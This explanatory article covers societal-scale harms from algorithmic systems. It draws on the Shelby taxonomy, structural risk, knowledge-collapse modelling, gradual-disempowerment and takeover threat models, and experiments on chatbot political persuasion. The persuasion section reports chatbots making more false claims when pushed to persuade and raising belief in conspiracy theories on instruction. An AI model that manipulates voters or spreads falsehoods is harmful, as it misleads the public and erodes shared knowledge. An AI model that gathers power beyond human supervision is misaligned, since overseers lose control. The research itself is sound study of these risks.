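# Social system harms: societal-scale damage from algorithmic systems

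## What social system harms are and how they relate to structural risk

Social system harms, also called societal harms, are damage that algorithmic systems do to what a whole society relies on: its public knowledge, culture, political institutions, economy and natural environment. An algorithmic system here means software that ranks, predicts, decides or generates content, from a fixed rule to a large AI model, together with the setting in which people use it. *Sociotechnical Harms of Algorithmic Systems* (Shelby, Rismani and colleagues, 2023) lists social system harms as one of five categories in its taxonomy. All five are sociotechnical harms, which arise from a technical system and social conditions acting together. For example, a face-recognition program that makes more errors on dark-skinned faces does little damage in a laboratory but a great deal when police arrest people based on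 its matches.

AI safety researchers use a related concept, structural risk, for risk that arises because a technology changes the incentives and environment in which people act, even if nobody misuses it and it works as intended. Social system harms and structural risk share many examples, but the two concepts come from different literatures and are used to answer different questions.

### Building the taxonomy

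Renee Shelby, a researcher at Google, and her ten co-authors carried out a scoping review, a survey that maps a field, to learn how computing researchers describe harm. In February 2022 they searched the ACM Guide to Computing Literature, a large index of computing research, for phrases such as "algorithmic harm", "data harm" and "allocative harm". The search returned 118 papers, or 85 without duplicates. They found 125 more sources by following citations and searching the publications of non-profit and professional organisations. They dropped 38 that did not meet their criteria or that they could not obtain in full, which left 172.

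Two researchers independently read the sources and entered each description of a harm in a spreadsheet. A harm they had not met before received a new label, or code. They stopped looking for sources when further reading gave them no new themes, and finished this stage in July 2022. Then they merged codes that meant the same thing, such as "physical harm" and "physical injury", and gathered the rest into clusters. Where one term dominated a cluster, it became the cluster's name. The team went through this grouping three times, and arrived at five categories:

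- Representational harms (14 codes) occur when a system reproduces unjust beliefs about social groups, as when online searches for typically Black first names brought up more advertisements containing the word "arrest".
- Allocative harms (11 codes) occur when a system withholds resources or opportunities from disadvantaged groups, for example by showing housing advertisements to some racial groups only.
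- Quality-of-service harms (10 codes) occur when a system works worse for some groups than for others: one study of speech recognition found word error rates of 0.35 for Black speakers and 0.19 for white speakers.
- Interpersonal harms (66 codes) occur when technology damages relations between people or takes away a person's control, as when a man tracks his former partner through her car's app.
- Social system harms (68 codes) occur when algorithmic systems damage society-wide arrangements and make them more unequal or less stable.

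The names of the first three categories were already standard in research on responsible machine learning. The team formed the interpersonal and social system categories only during the grouping, which may be why they are the largest and loosest. Each code is a way of describing harm that the team found in the literature, so a category's size doesn't indicate how common its harms are.

### The definition and the five sub-types

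Shelby and colleagues define social system harms as the adverse large-scale effects of algorithmic systems. People often feel these effects only indirectly. The effects arise through a chain of consequences and need not come from any single incident or faulty output. They damage an emergent property of society, meaning a feature of the whole that no single part has by itself, such as trust in elections.

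The reference for this idea is Nancy Leveson's work on safety engineering, where emergence has a practical use. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026), a study of what AI developers could learn from past disasters, ties risk to the structure of a system, so defences have to go where the structure produces danger. The older "Swiss cheese model" of accidents instead assumes that failures are random. The study also separates a hazard, a condition that can lead to a loss, from the loss itself. A public that can no longer tell real recordings from forged ones already faces a hazard, even if no election has yet gone wrong because of it.

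Information harms, the first of the five sub-types, are damage to the ways a society produces and circulates knowledge. They include misinformation, which is misleading regardless of intent, disinformation, which is deliberately false, and malinformation, which is true but shared to hurt someone. Dominant viewpoints can also crowd out other ways of knowing. Shelby and colleagues give an example that involves no falsehood, in which people receive more and more of their information through algorithmic selection and many do not understand how the selection limits what they see. Epistemic erosion, the gradual weakening of a society's ability to produce, check and share knowledge, would also belong under this heading.

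The example of cultural harm is an image search for "thug" that returned mostly pictures of Black men. A participant in the original study saw this as damage to the whole Black community, because whatever hurts Black men hurts their families. Shelby and colleagues stress the erasure of groups and the export of Eurocentric ideas to the Global South. They say much less about homogenization, the loss of variety across many people's works or ideas, though they note that algorithmic technologies can close off alternative ways of understanding the world.

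Political and civic harms include election interference, censorship, and surveillance that disproportionately affects people of color. Automated accounts, for instance, can harass opponents and create a false appearance of wide agreement. Political and civic harms also include wrongful arrests and errors in court transcripts, which happen to one person at a time but also reduce civil liberties and impair the legal system.

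Macro socio-economic harms include imbalances of economic power, digital divides, and effects on labor such as exploitative data work, worse working conditions, deskilling and unemployment caused by technology. They also include the "flash crash", a sudden market collapse that can follow when automated financial systems fail at scale. Related harms can fall into different categories. If a language model draws on an artist's ideas and the artist loses income, that is an allocative harm, whereas damage to the creative economy as a whole is macro socio-economic. Loss of political power is a political and civic harm, so the taxonomy has no single category for power concentration, the gathering of economic or political control in few hands. "Increased labor", despite its name, is a quality-of-service harm. It means the extra effort people make when, for example, they change their accent so that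 a voice assistant understands them.

Environmental harms arise at every stage of computing equipment's life, from mining to use to disposal. Sources include the energy needed to train models, the water and fuel that server farms consume, and the electronic waste they leave. The burdens are uneven, since consumption in rich economies depends on extraction in poorer ones.

### Why individual remedies miss societal harm

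If a wrongful arrest can count as a social system harm, the category needs a test of what makes a harm societal. Nathalie Smuha, a legal scholar at KU Leuven, offers one in *Beyond the individual* (2021). She treats harm as a wrongful setback to an interest and asks whose interest is set back.

Her main example is a face-recognition system that is biased against people of color. A person who faces discrimination because of it suffers individual harm. Collective harm is the sum of such harms across everyone in the affected group, whose members may be strangers to each other. The system also causes societal harm, because people of every skin color, including those who never encounter it, have an interest in living in a society that treats its citizens equally, and using the system sets that interest back. A court that relies on opaque software can likewise damage the rule of law for people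 who never appear before a judge.

Smuha's legal argument depends little on whether this wider interest is separate from individual interests or is simply an individual interest that very many people share. European Union law mostly relies on people who can show that someone infringed their own rights or directly harmed them, and an interest in living among equals is hard to present as a personal loss.

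Smuha gives three reasons why people may not sue even when they have a right to invoke. The first, which she calls the knowledge gap problem, is that AI systems and their uses are so opaque that people may not know they have been harmed, let alone be able to prove the cause. The threshold problem arises when someone knows of the harm but finds it too small to justify the cost of a lawsuit, although the damage to society may be large. The egocentrism problem arises when a person agrees to the practice in exchange for a service. For example, someone may give personal data to a free app, and a campaign may later use that data to manipulate voters who never consented.

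Other features of societal harm make a legal case harder still. The damage often shows only after years, and thousands of uses of a system may cause harm even when a single use is fairly harmless. Shelby and colleagues borrow Smuha's phrase for this, the "widespread, repetitive or accumulative character" of the practice. (AI-safety writers use a similar term, accumulative risk, for catastrophe caused by many smaller harms that compound over time.) Many parties also share responsibility: the makers of a system's components, the staff of the organisation that uses it, and the network of organisations that use similar systems.

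Smuha models her remedy on environmental law, where pollution posed the same difficulty. Environmental law requires impact assessments with public participation, provides funding for independent monitoring, and lets people challenge certain public decisions without proving personal injury. She found little of this in the European Commission's April 2021 proposal for an AI law. Its ban on manipulative systems, for instance, applied only where they caused "physical or psychological harm", which left out manipulation that damages an election but injures nobody. She also concedes that an oil spill is much easier to measure than a decline in the rule of law, which weakens the parallel.

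### The structural perspective

The concept of structural risk began as a criticism of how people classified the dangers of AI. In 2019 people usually divided these dangers into misuse, where someone uses a system unethically, and accidents, where a system behaves in ways its makers did not intend. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) objected in *Thinking About Risks From AI* that both categories direct attention to the last step in a chain of causes, and so to one culprit or one faulty system.

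Zwetsloot and Dafoe illustrate structural risk with the outbreak of the First World War. European railways ran on interlocking schedules, so governments had to mobilise their armies quickly and completely or not at all. According to a prominent interpretation, this helped to turn largely defensive decisions into a general war. The railways worked as designed and nobody misused them. Zwetsloot and Dafoe acknowledge that historians still debate how much the railways mattered, so the example is more useful for explaining the mechanism than for proving it.

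Zwetsloot and Dafoe distinguish structural risk from misuse and accidents by asking what would have prevented the harm. Someone thinking about misuse imagines a malicious person with less access or different motives, and someone thinking about accidents imagines a more careful engineer. Zwetsloot and Dafoe assume that in many situations changing any one agent would leave the risk about the same. They compare this to an avalanche, where asking why the slope became so steep can be more useful than asking what set off the slide.

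AI can change the structure in which people act, and that structure can also influence AI. For example, if AI allowed one nuclear power to track another's hidden missiles and submarines, the second might fear losing its ability to retaliate and so escalate first in a crisis. This could lead to a war in which no AI system took part. Zwetsloot and Dafoe leave open how plausible this is. They also list monopolistic markets, which could arise if AI favors big companies, and the displacement of workers where machines are cheaper.

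Structure can also shape what people do with AI. In 2018 an Uber self-driving car killed a person. Investigators found that the car had detected the victim early enough for emergency braking to prevent the crash, although early commentary had blamed its vision system. Engineers had switched the emergency brake off because they feared an oversensitive brake would make the car look bad beside its competitors, and because they felt pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of cutting their unit. Better engineers might have helped, but they would have faced the same pressure.

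Later writers disagree about whether "structural" describes a way of looking at risks or a kind of risk. *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, a forum post written with Jess Whittlestone, takes the first view. It argues that any risk, including accidents and misuse, can have structural causes, so it makes no sense to ask what share of the danger from AI is structural. *Why I hate the “accident vs. misuse” AI x-risk dichotomy*, a forum post from January 2023, classes the large majority of existential risk from AI as structural and likens it to climate change. Kilian (2024), in *Beyond Accidents and Misuse*, develops the concept with tools from the study of complex systems and describes "emergent, system-level dynamics" that go beyond system failures and malicious use.

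*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper that Dafoe co-wrote, defines structural harms more exactly. They are harms that arise from interactions among several people, organisations or AI systems, and that no change to one person's behaviour, one system's alignment or one system's safety controls would have prevented. The paper treats structural risk as one of four risk areas, alongside misuse, misalignment and mistakes, and notes that the areas overlap.

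### Two ways of sorting the same events

Shelby and colleagues' taxonomy and work on structural risk both go beyond blaming a single culprit. The taxonomy sorts harms mainly by who or what suffers, while the structural perspective concerns causes. An event can therefore be a social system harm without having structural causes, or the reverse.

The Uber crash had structural causes, but it harmed one person rather than a social system. Shelby and colleagues class collisions as interpersonal harms, under diminished health and well-being. A government that uses automated accounts to disrupt a rival's election harms a political system, but the cause is most plainly described as misuse. Monopolistic markets that grow out of ordinary competition would be both a structural risk and a social system harm. Even the election case is partly structural, since *Clarifications about structural risk from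 AI* mentions that language models make mass misinformation cheaper, which gives bad actors more reason to produce it.

The difference matters for preventing harm. Shelby and colleagues wrote for practitioners who try to foresee what their products will do. Shah and colleagues left structural risks out of their technical program because an AI developer can do little about them alone. Addressing them often requires new norms or institutions. A product team might use the taxonomy correctly, foresee that its software will push down wages in some trade, and still be unable to stop this because a competitor would sell the same software.

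### Limits and a later extension

Shelby and colleagues acknowledge that most of their material is academic work in English with a Western outlook, and that they did not survey the work of community advocates. They warn that a fixed list can narrow what its users imagine, and that using the taxonomy solely to add up how much harm a system does would be a mistake. The search terms also matter, because the initial list included "allocative harm" and "representational harm" but neither "societal harm" nor "structural risk". They stopped reading in July 2022, before ChatGPT and the wide public use of chatbots, so the entries on generative models are largely predictions.

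Wang, Kameswaran and Kacorri (2025), in *Toward A Taxonomy of Algorithmic Harms for Disability*, applied the categories to the narrower subject of harms to disabled people. They found 423 publications, kept 76, and labeled 175 instances of harm, which they grouped into 48 patterns. One civic harm is that signature-matching software used to detect fraudulent votes can wrongly flag the ballots of blind people and people with motor disabilities.

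Three of the patterns were new. Users with sensory disabilities may be unable to check what a system tells them. Organisations may rush to adopt cheap assistive technology that undermines better support, such as human sign-language interpreters. The third pattern is a societal harm that Wang and colleagues class as cultural. Systems that treat disability as a defect to detect or cure lend authority to the "medical model" of disability, which many disabled people reject. The categories were hard to separate here too. Wang and colleagues class the inability to check a system's output as a quality-of-service harm in their introduction but as an interpersonal harm in their results.

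Interpersonal harms were the largest group, with 61 instances, and the search found no direct example of environmental harm. Wang and colleagues caution against reading these figures as real-world frequencies, because they chose publications that focus on the experiences of individual users. Such publications record effects on those users far more readily than effects on the environment or the labor market.

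## Theory and expert forecasts of long-run damage

Damage to public knowledge or political institutions may build up over decades, and little of it shows up in records of harm to individual users. Researchers have therefore tried to predict how it could happen. The most precise attempt is an economic model of epistemic erosion.

### How good advice could shrink shared knowledge

*AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) models what happens to a community when AI gives each person good advice about their own situation. It distinguishes general knowledge that is useful to everyone, such as how a disease works, from context-specific knowledge about a single case, such as one patient's symptoms. In the model, context-specific knowledge is useless without general knowledge. For example, a doctor who sees the symptoms but misunderstands the disease cannot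 treat it.

The effort people make to learn about their own case also adds a little to general knowledge. A programmer who tracks down a rare bug mainly wants her own software to work, but if she posts the solution online, she helps many others. She gains almost nothing from helping them, so their benefit doesn't affect how hard she works. If an AI system tells her how to fix the bug, she sensibly makes less effort, and her software may work just as well, but she has less to share. When everyone does this, the next generation inherits less general knowledge, which makes studying one's own case less rewarding and reduces effort further.

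A simplified example, not taken from the paper, shows the first part of this process. Suppose a stock of knowledge loses 10% of its value each year because the world changes, and people working at full effort add 10 units a year. The stock settles at 100 units, where losses equal additions. If AI advice halves people's effort, they add only 5 units a year, and the stock shrinks slowly toward 50. After ten years it is still about 67.

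The example shows a decline rather than the collapse described in the model, because effort stays at half however small the stock becomes. In a collapse, additions shrink faster than losses. If people with a stock of 50 found learning so unrewarding that they added only 2.5 units, the stock would fall to 47.5. They would then make even less effort, and the stock would keep falling toward zero.

### The condition for collapse

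Acemoglu and colleagues represent general knowledge as an estimate of something that keeps changing. The stock X is the precision of that estimate, so X is large when the community is nearly certain. From one period to the next it follows this rule:

1/Xₜ₊₁ = 1/(Xₜ + λ·I·eₜ) + Σ²

Here e is each person's effort, I is the size of the community that pools its knowledge, and λ is how much a unit of effort adds to the stock. Σ² measures how much the world changes between periods, which makes old knowledge less accurate.

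People choose the effort at which the cost of a little more equals the benefit. With the constants collected into c and k, the condition is:

e^(α−1) = c·G(X)·g(s + k·e + τ)

The left side is the burden of a little more effort, and α, which is greater than 1, sets how steeply that burden rises. On the right, s is what people already know about their own case, k·e is what they learn through effort, and τ is the accuracy of AI advice. The function g falls as the sum of these three rises, so better advice lowers the return on effort. G(X) is the probability that a person's general understanding is accurate enough, and it rises with the stock X.

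Whether the stock of knowledge can collapse depends on the elasticity of effort, ε = 1/(α−1), which is the percentage by which effort falls when its return falls by 1%. If ε is above 4, a community whose stock is small enough loses the rest of it. When the stock, X, is close to zero, replacing what the community loses takes effort proportional to X². The return on effort is proportional to the square root of X, so people make effort proportional to X^(ε/2). As X falls, this effort shrinks faster than the effort needed if ε exceeds 4.

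The threshold depends on the model's details. If each person's contribution to general knowledge grows with e^β instead of e, the threshold becomes 4/β.

When ε is above 4 and AI advice is not too accurate, a community that starts with plenty of general knowledge keeps most of it, while one that starts below a tipping point eventually loses it all. More accurate advice raises the tipping point and lowers the level of general knowledge that a knowledgeable community can sustain. Past a critical accuracy, every community ends up with no general knowledge. The AI's advice about individual cases is still accurate at that point, but nobody has the general knowledge to use it.

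When the elasticity ε is below 4, even a tiny stock recovers, so there is no self-reinforcing collapse. More accurate advice still lowers the level at which the stock settles, and that level approaches zero as accuracy increases without limit.

The model also implies that AI accuracy has a best level, beyond which further improvement makes people worse off in the long run. A regulator could withhold AI advice until the stock of knowledge recovers, then permanently limit the advice's accuracy by adding noise. Pooling human knowledge more widely always helps in the model, but the AI accuracy a community can tolerate grows only with the logarithm of its size. *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge*, by Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues, presents a companion model in which AI does the pooling. In that model, replacing specialised local systems with one global system worsens learning about at least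 one subject.

### Objections to the model

Kallel and El Louadi (2026), in *The tragedy of the cognitive commons*, accept that the mechanism is plausible but object that nobody has measured the elasticity on which collapse depends. It probably varies between occupations. Doctors and lawyers have licences and reputations to protect and face legal liability, so they may keep learning even when AI answers well. Kallel and El Louadi propose to measure how effort changes as companies introduce AI assistants. Their measurements would be useful, but comparing them directly with the threshold of 4 would be a mistake, because they would measure how effort responds to AI accuracy, while the threshold applies to how effort responds to its return.

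Critics also object that the model assumes AI cannot produce general knowledge, although AlphaFold's predictions of protein structures are available to every biologist. The basic model does assume this, but Acemoglu and colleagues also analyse a version in which AI adds directly to the stock of general knowledge. In that version the stock never reaches zero, though more accurate personal advice still lowers it. Acemoglu and colleagues expect AI to add most where a machine can check the answer, as in games and formal proofs. The objection is therefore strong for mathematics and weaker for subjects where checking is slow or expensive.

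The other objections concern what the model leaves out. It has two fixed kinds of knowledge, so it cannot count new skills people develop by working with AI. People have feared mental decline before. In Plato's *Phaedrus*, Socrates warns that writing will make learners forgetful. Kallel and El Louadi take the failure of such predictions as a reason for caution, but concede that AI can replace reasoning itself, whereas writing only stored its results. They prefer support for universities, professional bodies and open repositories to limits on accuracy, which they think are politically unrealistic because no company wants to make its product worse. Robbins, in *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, objects that the model has no overlapping generations. Each person makes one choice and then disappears, so nobody grows old and teaches the young. Robbins expects that including people who do would change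 the results on stability.

The evidence so far covers only parts of the process. Kallel and El Louadi cite a 2024 study by del Rio-Chanona and colleagues, which found that questions on the programming site Stack Overflow fell by about a quarter in the six months after ChatGPT's release, relative to comparable platforms. The decline fits the model, but programmers may have moved their discussions elsewhere, or used the time they saved to solve harder problems and share the solutions.

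Kallel and El Louadi suggest also testing whether AI advice gets worse as general knowledge declines. Acemoglu and colleagues treat the accuracy of AI advice as a constant in their equations, so if the advice stayed good, it would be evidence against Kallel and El Louadi's version of the feedback but not against the original model.

### Catastrophe through many smaller harms

The loss of shared knowledge would be one harm among several, and *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) considers their combined effect. An existential catastrophe is human extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's potential to thrive. Most writers have imagined AI causing one suddenly, for example through a takeover by a superintelligent system. Kasirzadeh calls this the decisive hypothesis. Under her alternative, the accumulative hypothesis, the risk comes from a "build-up of a series of smaller,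 lower-severity disruptions over time". These disruptions weaken markets, democratic institutions and trust until a triggering event, which may be modest, causes a collapse from which society cannot recover.

Many of these disruptions are social system harms, such as misinformation, mass surveillance and worker displacement. Researchers usually separate them from existential risks because they are more local and less severe. Kasirzadeh argues that this separation hides a causal connection, since failures in one weakened system can spread to others. She does not estimate how much damage would bring a society to the critical point. This makes the hypothesis hard to test, because a rise in harms could precede either collapse or recovery.

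### Losing power without a seizure

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) describe how people could lose control of their societies without any AI system or group of people setting out to take it. They argue that economies, states and cultures serve people reasonably well partly because these systems need people to function. People control them explicitly by voting, striking and choosing what to buy. They also have implicit influence, because a government that needs its citizens' taxes, labor and military service has a reason to educate them and keep their support, even without elections. In the United States, consumer spending is about 70% of GDP and labor receives about 60%, so companies need people as both customers and workers.

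AI could remove this dependence through a series of ordinary decisions. A company that has people check every decision may lose business to a competitor that lets AI systems decide faster. Students may avoid training for work that they expect AI to do, leaving employers with fewer skilled people to hire. As wages fall, people have less to spend and strikes become less effective. A government funded by taxes on AI profits has less reason to listen to its citizens, and AI companies can use their wealth to influence its laws. The cause is structural in Zwetsloot and Dafoe's sense, since one company's restraint would change little. Kulveit and colleagues conclude that making each AI system do what its designers intend would not be enough to prevent this.

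An ideology that destroys the people who hold it tends to disappear with them, which has limited the harm that ideologies do. If AI systems produced and spread most ideas, a harmful ideology could survive without human followers.

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two degrees of disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people may be richer than today, but their share of influence shrinks. In absolute disempowerment, they struggle to meet basic needs, for example because AI-run businesses outbid them for land and energy.

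Discussions of power concentration usually concern a small group of people, such as the owners of AI companies, gaining control over everyone else. Kulveit and colleagues add the possibility that power passes to AI systems, and that even the owners lose control because the systems' work is too fast and complex for anyone to supervise. The two outcomes could look much the same at first. Both depend on AI replacing people in nearly all important work, because irreplaceable workers keep some bargaining power.

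### Would people resist?

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) criticises both gradual scenarios. He credits Kasirzadeh, and Kulveit and colleagues, with bringing social and political systems into the study of existential risk, but argues that they include only feedback that makes matters worse. In his view, they treat the public as passive and say too little about conflict. English textile workers broke power looms in 1811–1812, and Hollywood writers went on strike in 2023 partly to limit the use of AI. Jedlička thinks professionals who lose their jobs to AI may be better at organising than earlier displaced workers.

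He also doubts Kulveit and colleagues' suggestion that disempowerment would be global, because the European Union, China and the United States regulate AI and protect workers differently. Even the expectation of very powerful AI could cause a "social singularity", his term for an upheaval large enough to redirect AI's development.

Kulveit and colleagues ask whether people would notice the process and coordinate to stop it, and argue that economic pressure would also weaken the political and cultural means of doing so. Past protesters had leverage because employers needed workers and rulers needed soldiers and taxpayers, and AI could remove that leverage. Kulveit and colleagues also expect that those who hold back from using AI will eventually lose out to those who don't, which would apply to countries as well as companies.

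The disagreement is therefore largely about timing. Resistance has the best chance while AI still depends on human work, and Jedlička gives good reasons to expect it then. He doesn't show that it would succeed, and he acknowledges that the direct effects of machine-breaking were often short-lived, that governments may suppress a revolt and emerge stronger, and that some paths could still end in disempowerment. His argument makes a smooth, uniform decline seem less likely, but he doesn't estimate how much less.

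### What experts expect by 2030

For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) ran a Delphi study, in which experts answer anonymously, see each other's answers and reasons, and may then revise their own. The 272 experts came from 37 countries, and 214 completed all three rounds, held in September, October and November 2025. They rated the severity of 24 risks over the next five years, and each expert rated only the risks they knew about.

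For each risk, the experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm: negligible, minor, substantial, severe and catastrophic. They did this once assuming no additional measures against AI risks (business as usual) and once assuming "pragmatic and cost-effective" ones. The table gives the average probability of catastrophic harm, with 95% confidence intervals where Saeri and colleagues state them in the main text.

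| Risk | Experts in the field | Business as usual | With mitigation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power centralization | 80 | 18.0% (12.1–24.8) | 11% |
| False or misleading information | 71 | 12.8% (8.9–18.1) | between 5% and 10% |
| Inequality and unemployment | 66 | above 10% | 11% |
| Environmental harm | 34 | above 10% | 12% |

Only five of the 24 risks stayed above 10% even with mitigation, and three of them were among these four. Several experts gave as reasons that the companies that develop AI are also best placed to profit from it, or that inequality is already deeply rooted. Saeri and colleagues draw on the gradual disempowerment argument when they discuss such reasons, so the survey does not independently confirm it.

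The percentages are hard to interpret because "catastrophic" covers very different outcomes. A harm counts as catastrophic if it kills more than a million people, costs more than $100 billion, or causes an intangible disaster, such as the worldwide collapse of democracy or of people's ability to tell what is true. Treating a million deaths and $100 billion as equally bad values each life at $100,000. Saeri and colleagues themselves suggest that permanent authoritarian rule might be closer in severity to 100 million deaths than to one million. An expert who gave power centralization 18% might have been thinking of a fairly likely financial loss or a much less likely end of democracy, and the average does not distinguish between them.

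The financial scale also has a gap between severe harm, which ends at $10 billion, and catastrophic harm, which begins at $100 billion. The researchers created this gap when they raised the catastrophic threshold after a pilot test, because some risks already cause more than the original $10 billion in damage every year. Mitigation is vague too, so experts may have imagined quite different policies.

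Under business as usual, 18 of the 24 risks reached a probability of at least 10%. This does not imply that some catastrophe is almost certain, because many of the risks overlap or would occur together, and the study did not ask for a combined probability. Experts on a risk also tend to give higher probabilities of extreme outcomes than forecasters with a record of accurate predictions, and people who worry about AI may be more willing to join such a panel.

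The survey covers slow damage less well than sudden damage. Its five-year period is a short time for a stock of knowledge to decline, and Saeri and colleagues warn that experts may find it easier to picture a security disaster reaching the threshold than a gradual social change. The survey divides epistemic erosion among the categories of false information, large-scale disinformation and the "loss of consensus reality", which 21.6% of the experts named among their three greatest concerns.

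## Experiments on political persuasion and similarity in writing

The forecasts that Saeri and colleagues collected rest on expert judgement, but when an effect appears within minutes or months, researchers can measure it directly in a randomized experiment, where chance decides who uses an AI system. They have done this for two possible social system harms. The first is political persuasion, since chatbots could change how large numbers of people think and vote. The second is cultural homogenization, since people who write with the same few AI systems may produce more similar work.

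### How far a conversation moves opinion

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, December 2025) reports the largest persuasion experiments. In them, 76,977 adults in the United Kingdom discussed political issues with one of 19 language models. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, which lasted nine minutes on average. Compared with a control group that had no persuasive conversation, models instructed only to be as persuasive as possible moved opinion by 8.3 points, and models instructed to present facts and evidence moved it by 10.6 points.

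Hackenburg and colleagues also tested what makes a model persuasive. Giving it information about the participant, such as their age and political views, added only about 0.4 points. Training could matter more. In one method, a second model predicted which of at least 12 possible replies would persuade the participant most, and the chatbot sent that one. This raised the effect of Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, from about 6 points to about 9, matching a much larger version of GPT-4o. Anyone can download and adapt a model like this, so safeguards on the largest commercial models would not stop a determined campaign.

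Conversation also seems to make AI more persuasive. In the same experiments, chatting with GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive than reading a 200-word message it had written. However, Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, found no clear advantage for either interactive or tailored messages over a generic one. The result for tailored messages fits the small effect of personal information in the UK.

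Opinions about well-known candidates moved less. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, published in *Nature* the same month, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) recruited 2,306 US citizens before the 2024 presidential election. They randomly assigned each person a chatbot that argued for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump, so the study compared similar people who heard opposite cases. The participants knew the chatbot would try to persuade them, according to Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025).

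Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* reports that Harris voters who talked to a pro-Trump chatbot moved almost 4 points toward him on a 100-point scale, while Trump voters who talked to a pro-Harris chatbot moved 2.3 points toward her. In similar experiments with 1,530 Canadians and 2,118 Poles, people moved about 10 points toward the candidate they had liked less. Scientific American's *AI Chatbots Are Shockingly Good at Political Persuasion* reports that the largest shift was among about 500 people who discussed a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs, probably because people have firmer opinions about Trump than about a question they have rarely considered.

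Vargiu and Nai (2025), in *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, compare these effects with those of political advertising, which they estimate shifts vote choices by less than one percentage point. The comparison favors the chatbots because their effects are measured on a preference scale, where a person can move from 20 to 24 and still vote the same way. The US conversations seldom changed how people planned to vote.

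### Newer models and skilled humans

A persuasive chatbot matters more to society if it persuades better than the campaigns it would replace. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments with 10,417 people, in which chatbots running Claude 3.5 and Claude 3.7 were only about as persuasive as videos of human advocates.

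Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, tested newer models on 19,145 people and got a different result. One question was whether illegal immigrants should be eligible for in-state college tuition. Support was 20 percentage points higher among people who talked to a chatbot than among people who watched an unrelated video. A human advocate's video of 30 to 60 seconds raised support by 13.5 points. The chatbots had more time to make their case, typically writing more than 600 words per conversation. The researchers measured opinions only immediately afterwards. Instructing the models to use information made Claude and Grok more persuasive but cut GPT-5's effect from about 20 points to 11.

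*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared chatbots and people on equal terms by putting both in the same text chat, in four experiments with 6,923 participants. One group of human persuaders was made up of 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, who chose the issues and were paid to research them for about eight hours. The debaters moved opinion 8.3 points more than a chat with an AI about a neutral topic did, and the AI persuaders moved it 4.6 points more than the debaters did.

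When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and message length, it no longer did better than debaters who had practised against it. The AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation at full speed and about 12 when slowed down, so its advantage seems to come mainly from how much information it supplies.

In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) studied 14,779 UK adults, some of whom talked to a chatbot that urged them to sign a real petition. Those participants were more likely to sign than people who chatted about a neutral topic, by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 points in the second. The versions of the chatbot that changed opinions most were not the ones that won the most signatures. Chatbots mainly changed the opinions of people who did not yet support the petition, but mainly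 won signatures from people who already did.

### False claims and corrected beliefs

More persuasion often came with less accuracy. In the 2025 UK experiments, an automated fact-checker, whose ratings agreed well with professionals' ratings, rated 81% of the models' claims as accurate. For one version of GPT-4o, the share fell from 78% to 62% when it was told to emphasise information. In the most persuasive settings, models made 22 claims per conversation and 30% were inaccurate, which is six or seven inaccurate claims. On average, they made 5.6 claims per conversation and 16% were inaccurate, which is about one.

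David Rand, a senior author on both December 2025 papers, suggests that a model asked for many facts eventually runs out of accurate ones. A test by Hackenburg and colleagues supports this explanation. When they told one model to invent information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. The false claims therefore seem to be a by-product of making many arguments. In Lin and colleagues' experiments, chatbots in all three countries made more inaccurate claims for right-leaning candidates than for left-leaning ones, even when told to stick to facts.

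In the 2026 comparison with debaters, people who heard a larger share of false claims were hardly more likely to think their partner had lied. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion. Hackenburg and colleagues conclude that accuracy will depend more on the people who build and deploy the systems than on audiences.

The same ability can correct false beliefs. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) had a chatbot talk with people about a conspiracy theory they believed and respond to the specific evidence they gave for it. Their belief fell by about 20% on average, and the effect lasted at least two months. In *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026), Costello and colleagues told a chatbot to argue for conspiracy theories, and it raised belief about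 as much as a chatbot arguing against them lowered it. A chatbot's effect on public knowledge therefore depends heavily on its instructions, and thus on who writes them.

*A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) describes experiments in which some participants saw a general warning before talking to a persuasive chatbot. As the title indicates, the warning gave them some protection.

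### From one person to a population

Chen and colleagues point out that a voter must receive a message before accepting it, and that most experiments measure only the second step. A rough calculation can include both. Suppose that a conversation shifts opinion by 5 points, that a campaign reaches 10% of voters, and that 40% of the effect survives until election day. All three figures are assumptions. The average shift across the electorate is then:

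5 × 0.10 × 0.40 = 0.2 points

If each point were a percentage point of the vote, an effect of this size would matter only in a very close election. The share of the effect that lasts is the easiest of the three figures to check, because several researchers questioned their participants again later.

| Experiment | Time since conversation | Share of effect left |
|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues, US election | one month | about a third |
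| Hackenburg and colleagues, UK issues | one month | 36–42% |
| Chen and colleagues, immigration | five weeks | 57% |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, AI and human persuaders | 5 to 10 months | 14% |

Assuming that 40% of the effect lasts until the vote is reasonable for a conversation held a month before, but too high for one held the previous winter. In the longest follow-up, the AI's effect fell from 12.9 points to 1.9. If 10% of voters are reached, that is 0.19 points across the electorate, so a much stronger conversation held early has about the same result as a weaker one held closer to the vote.

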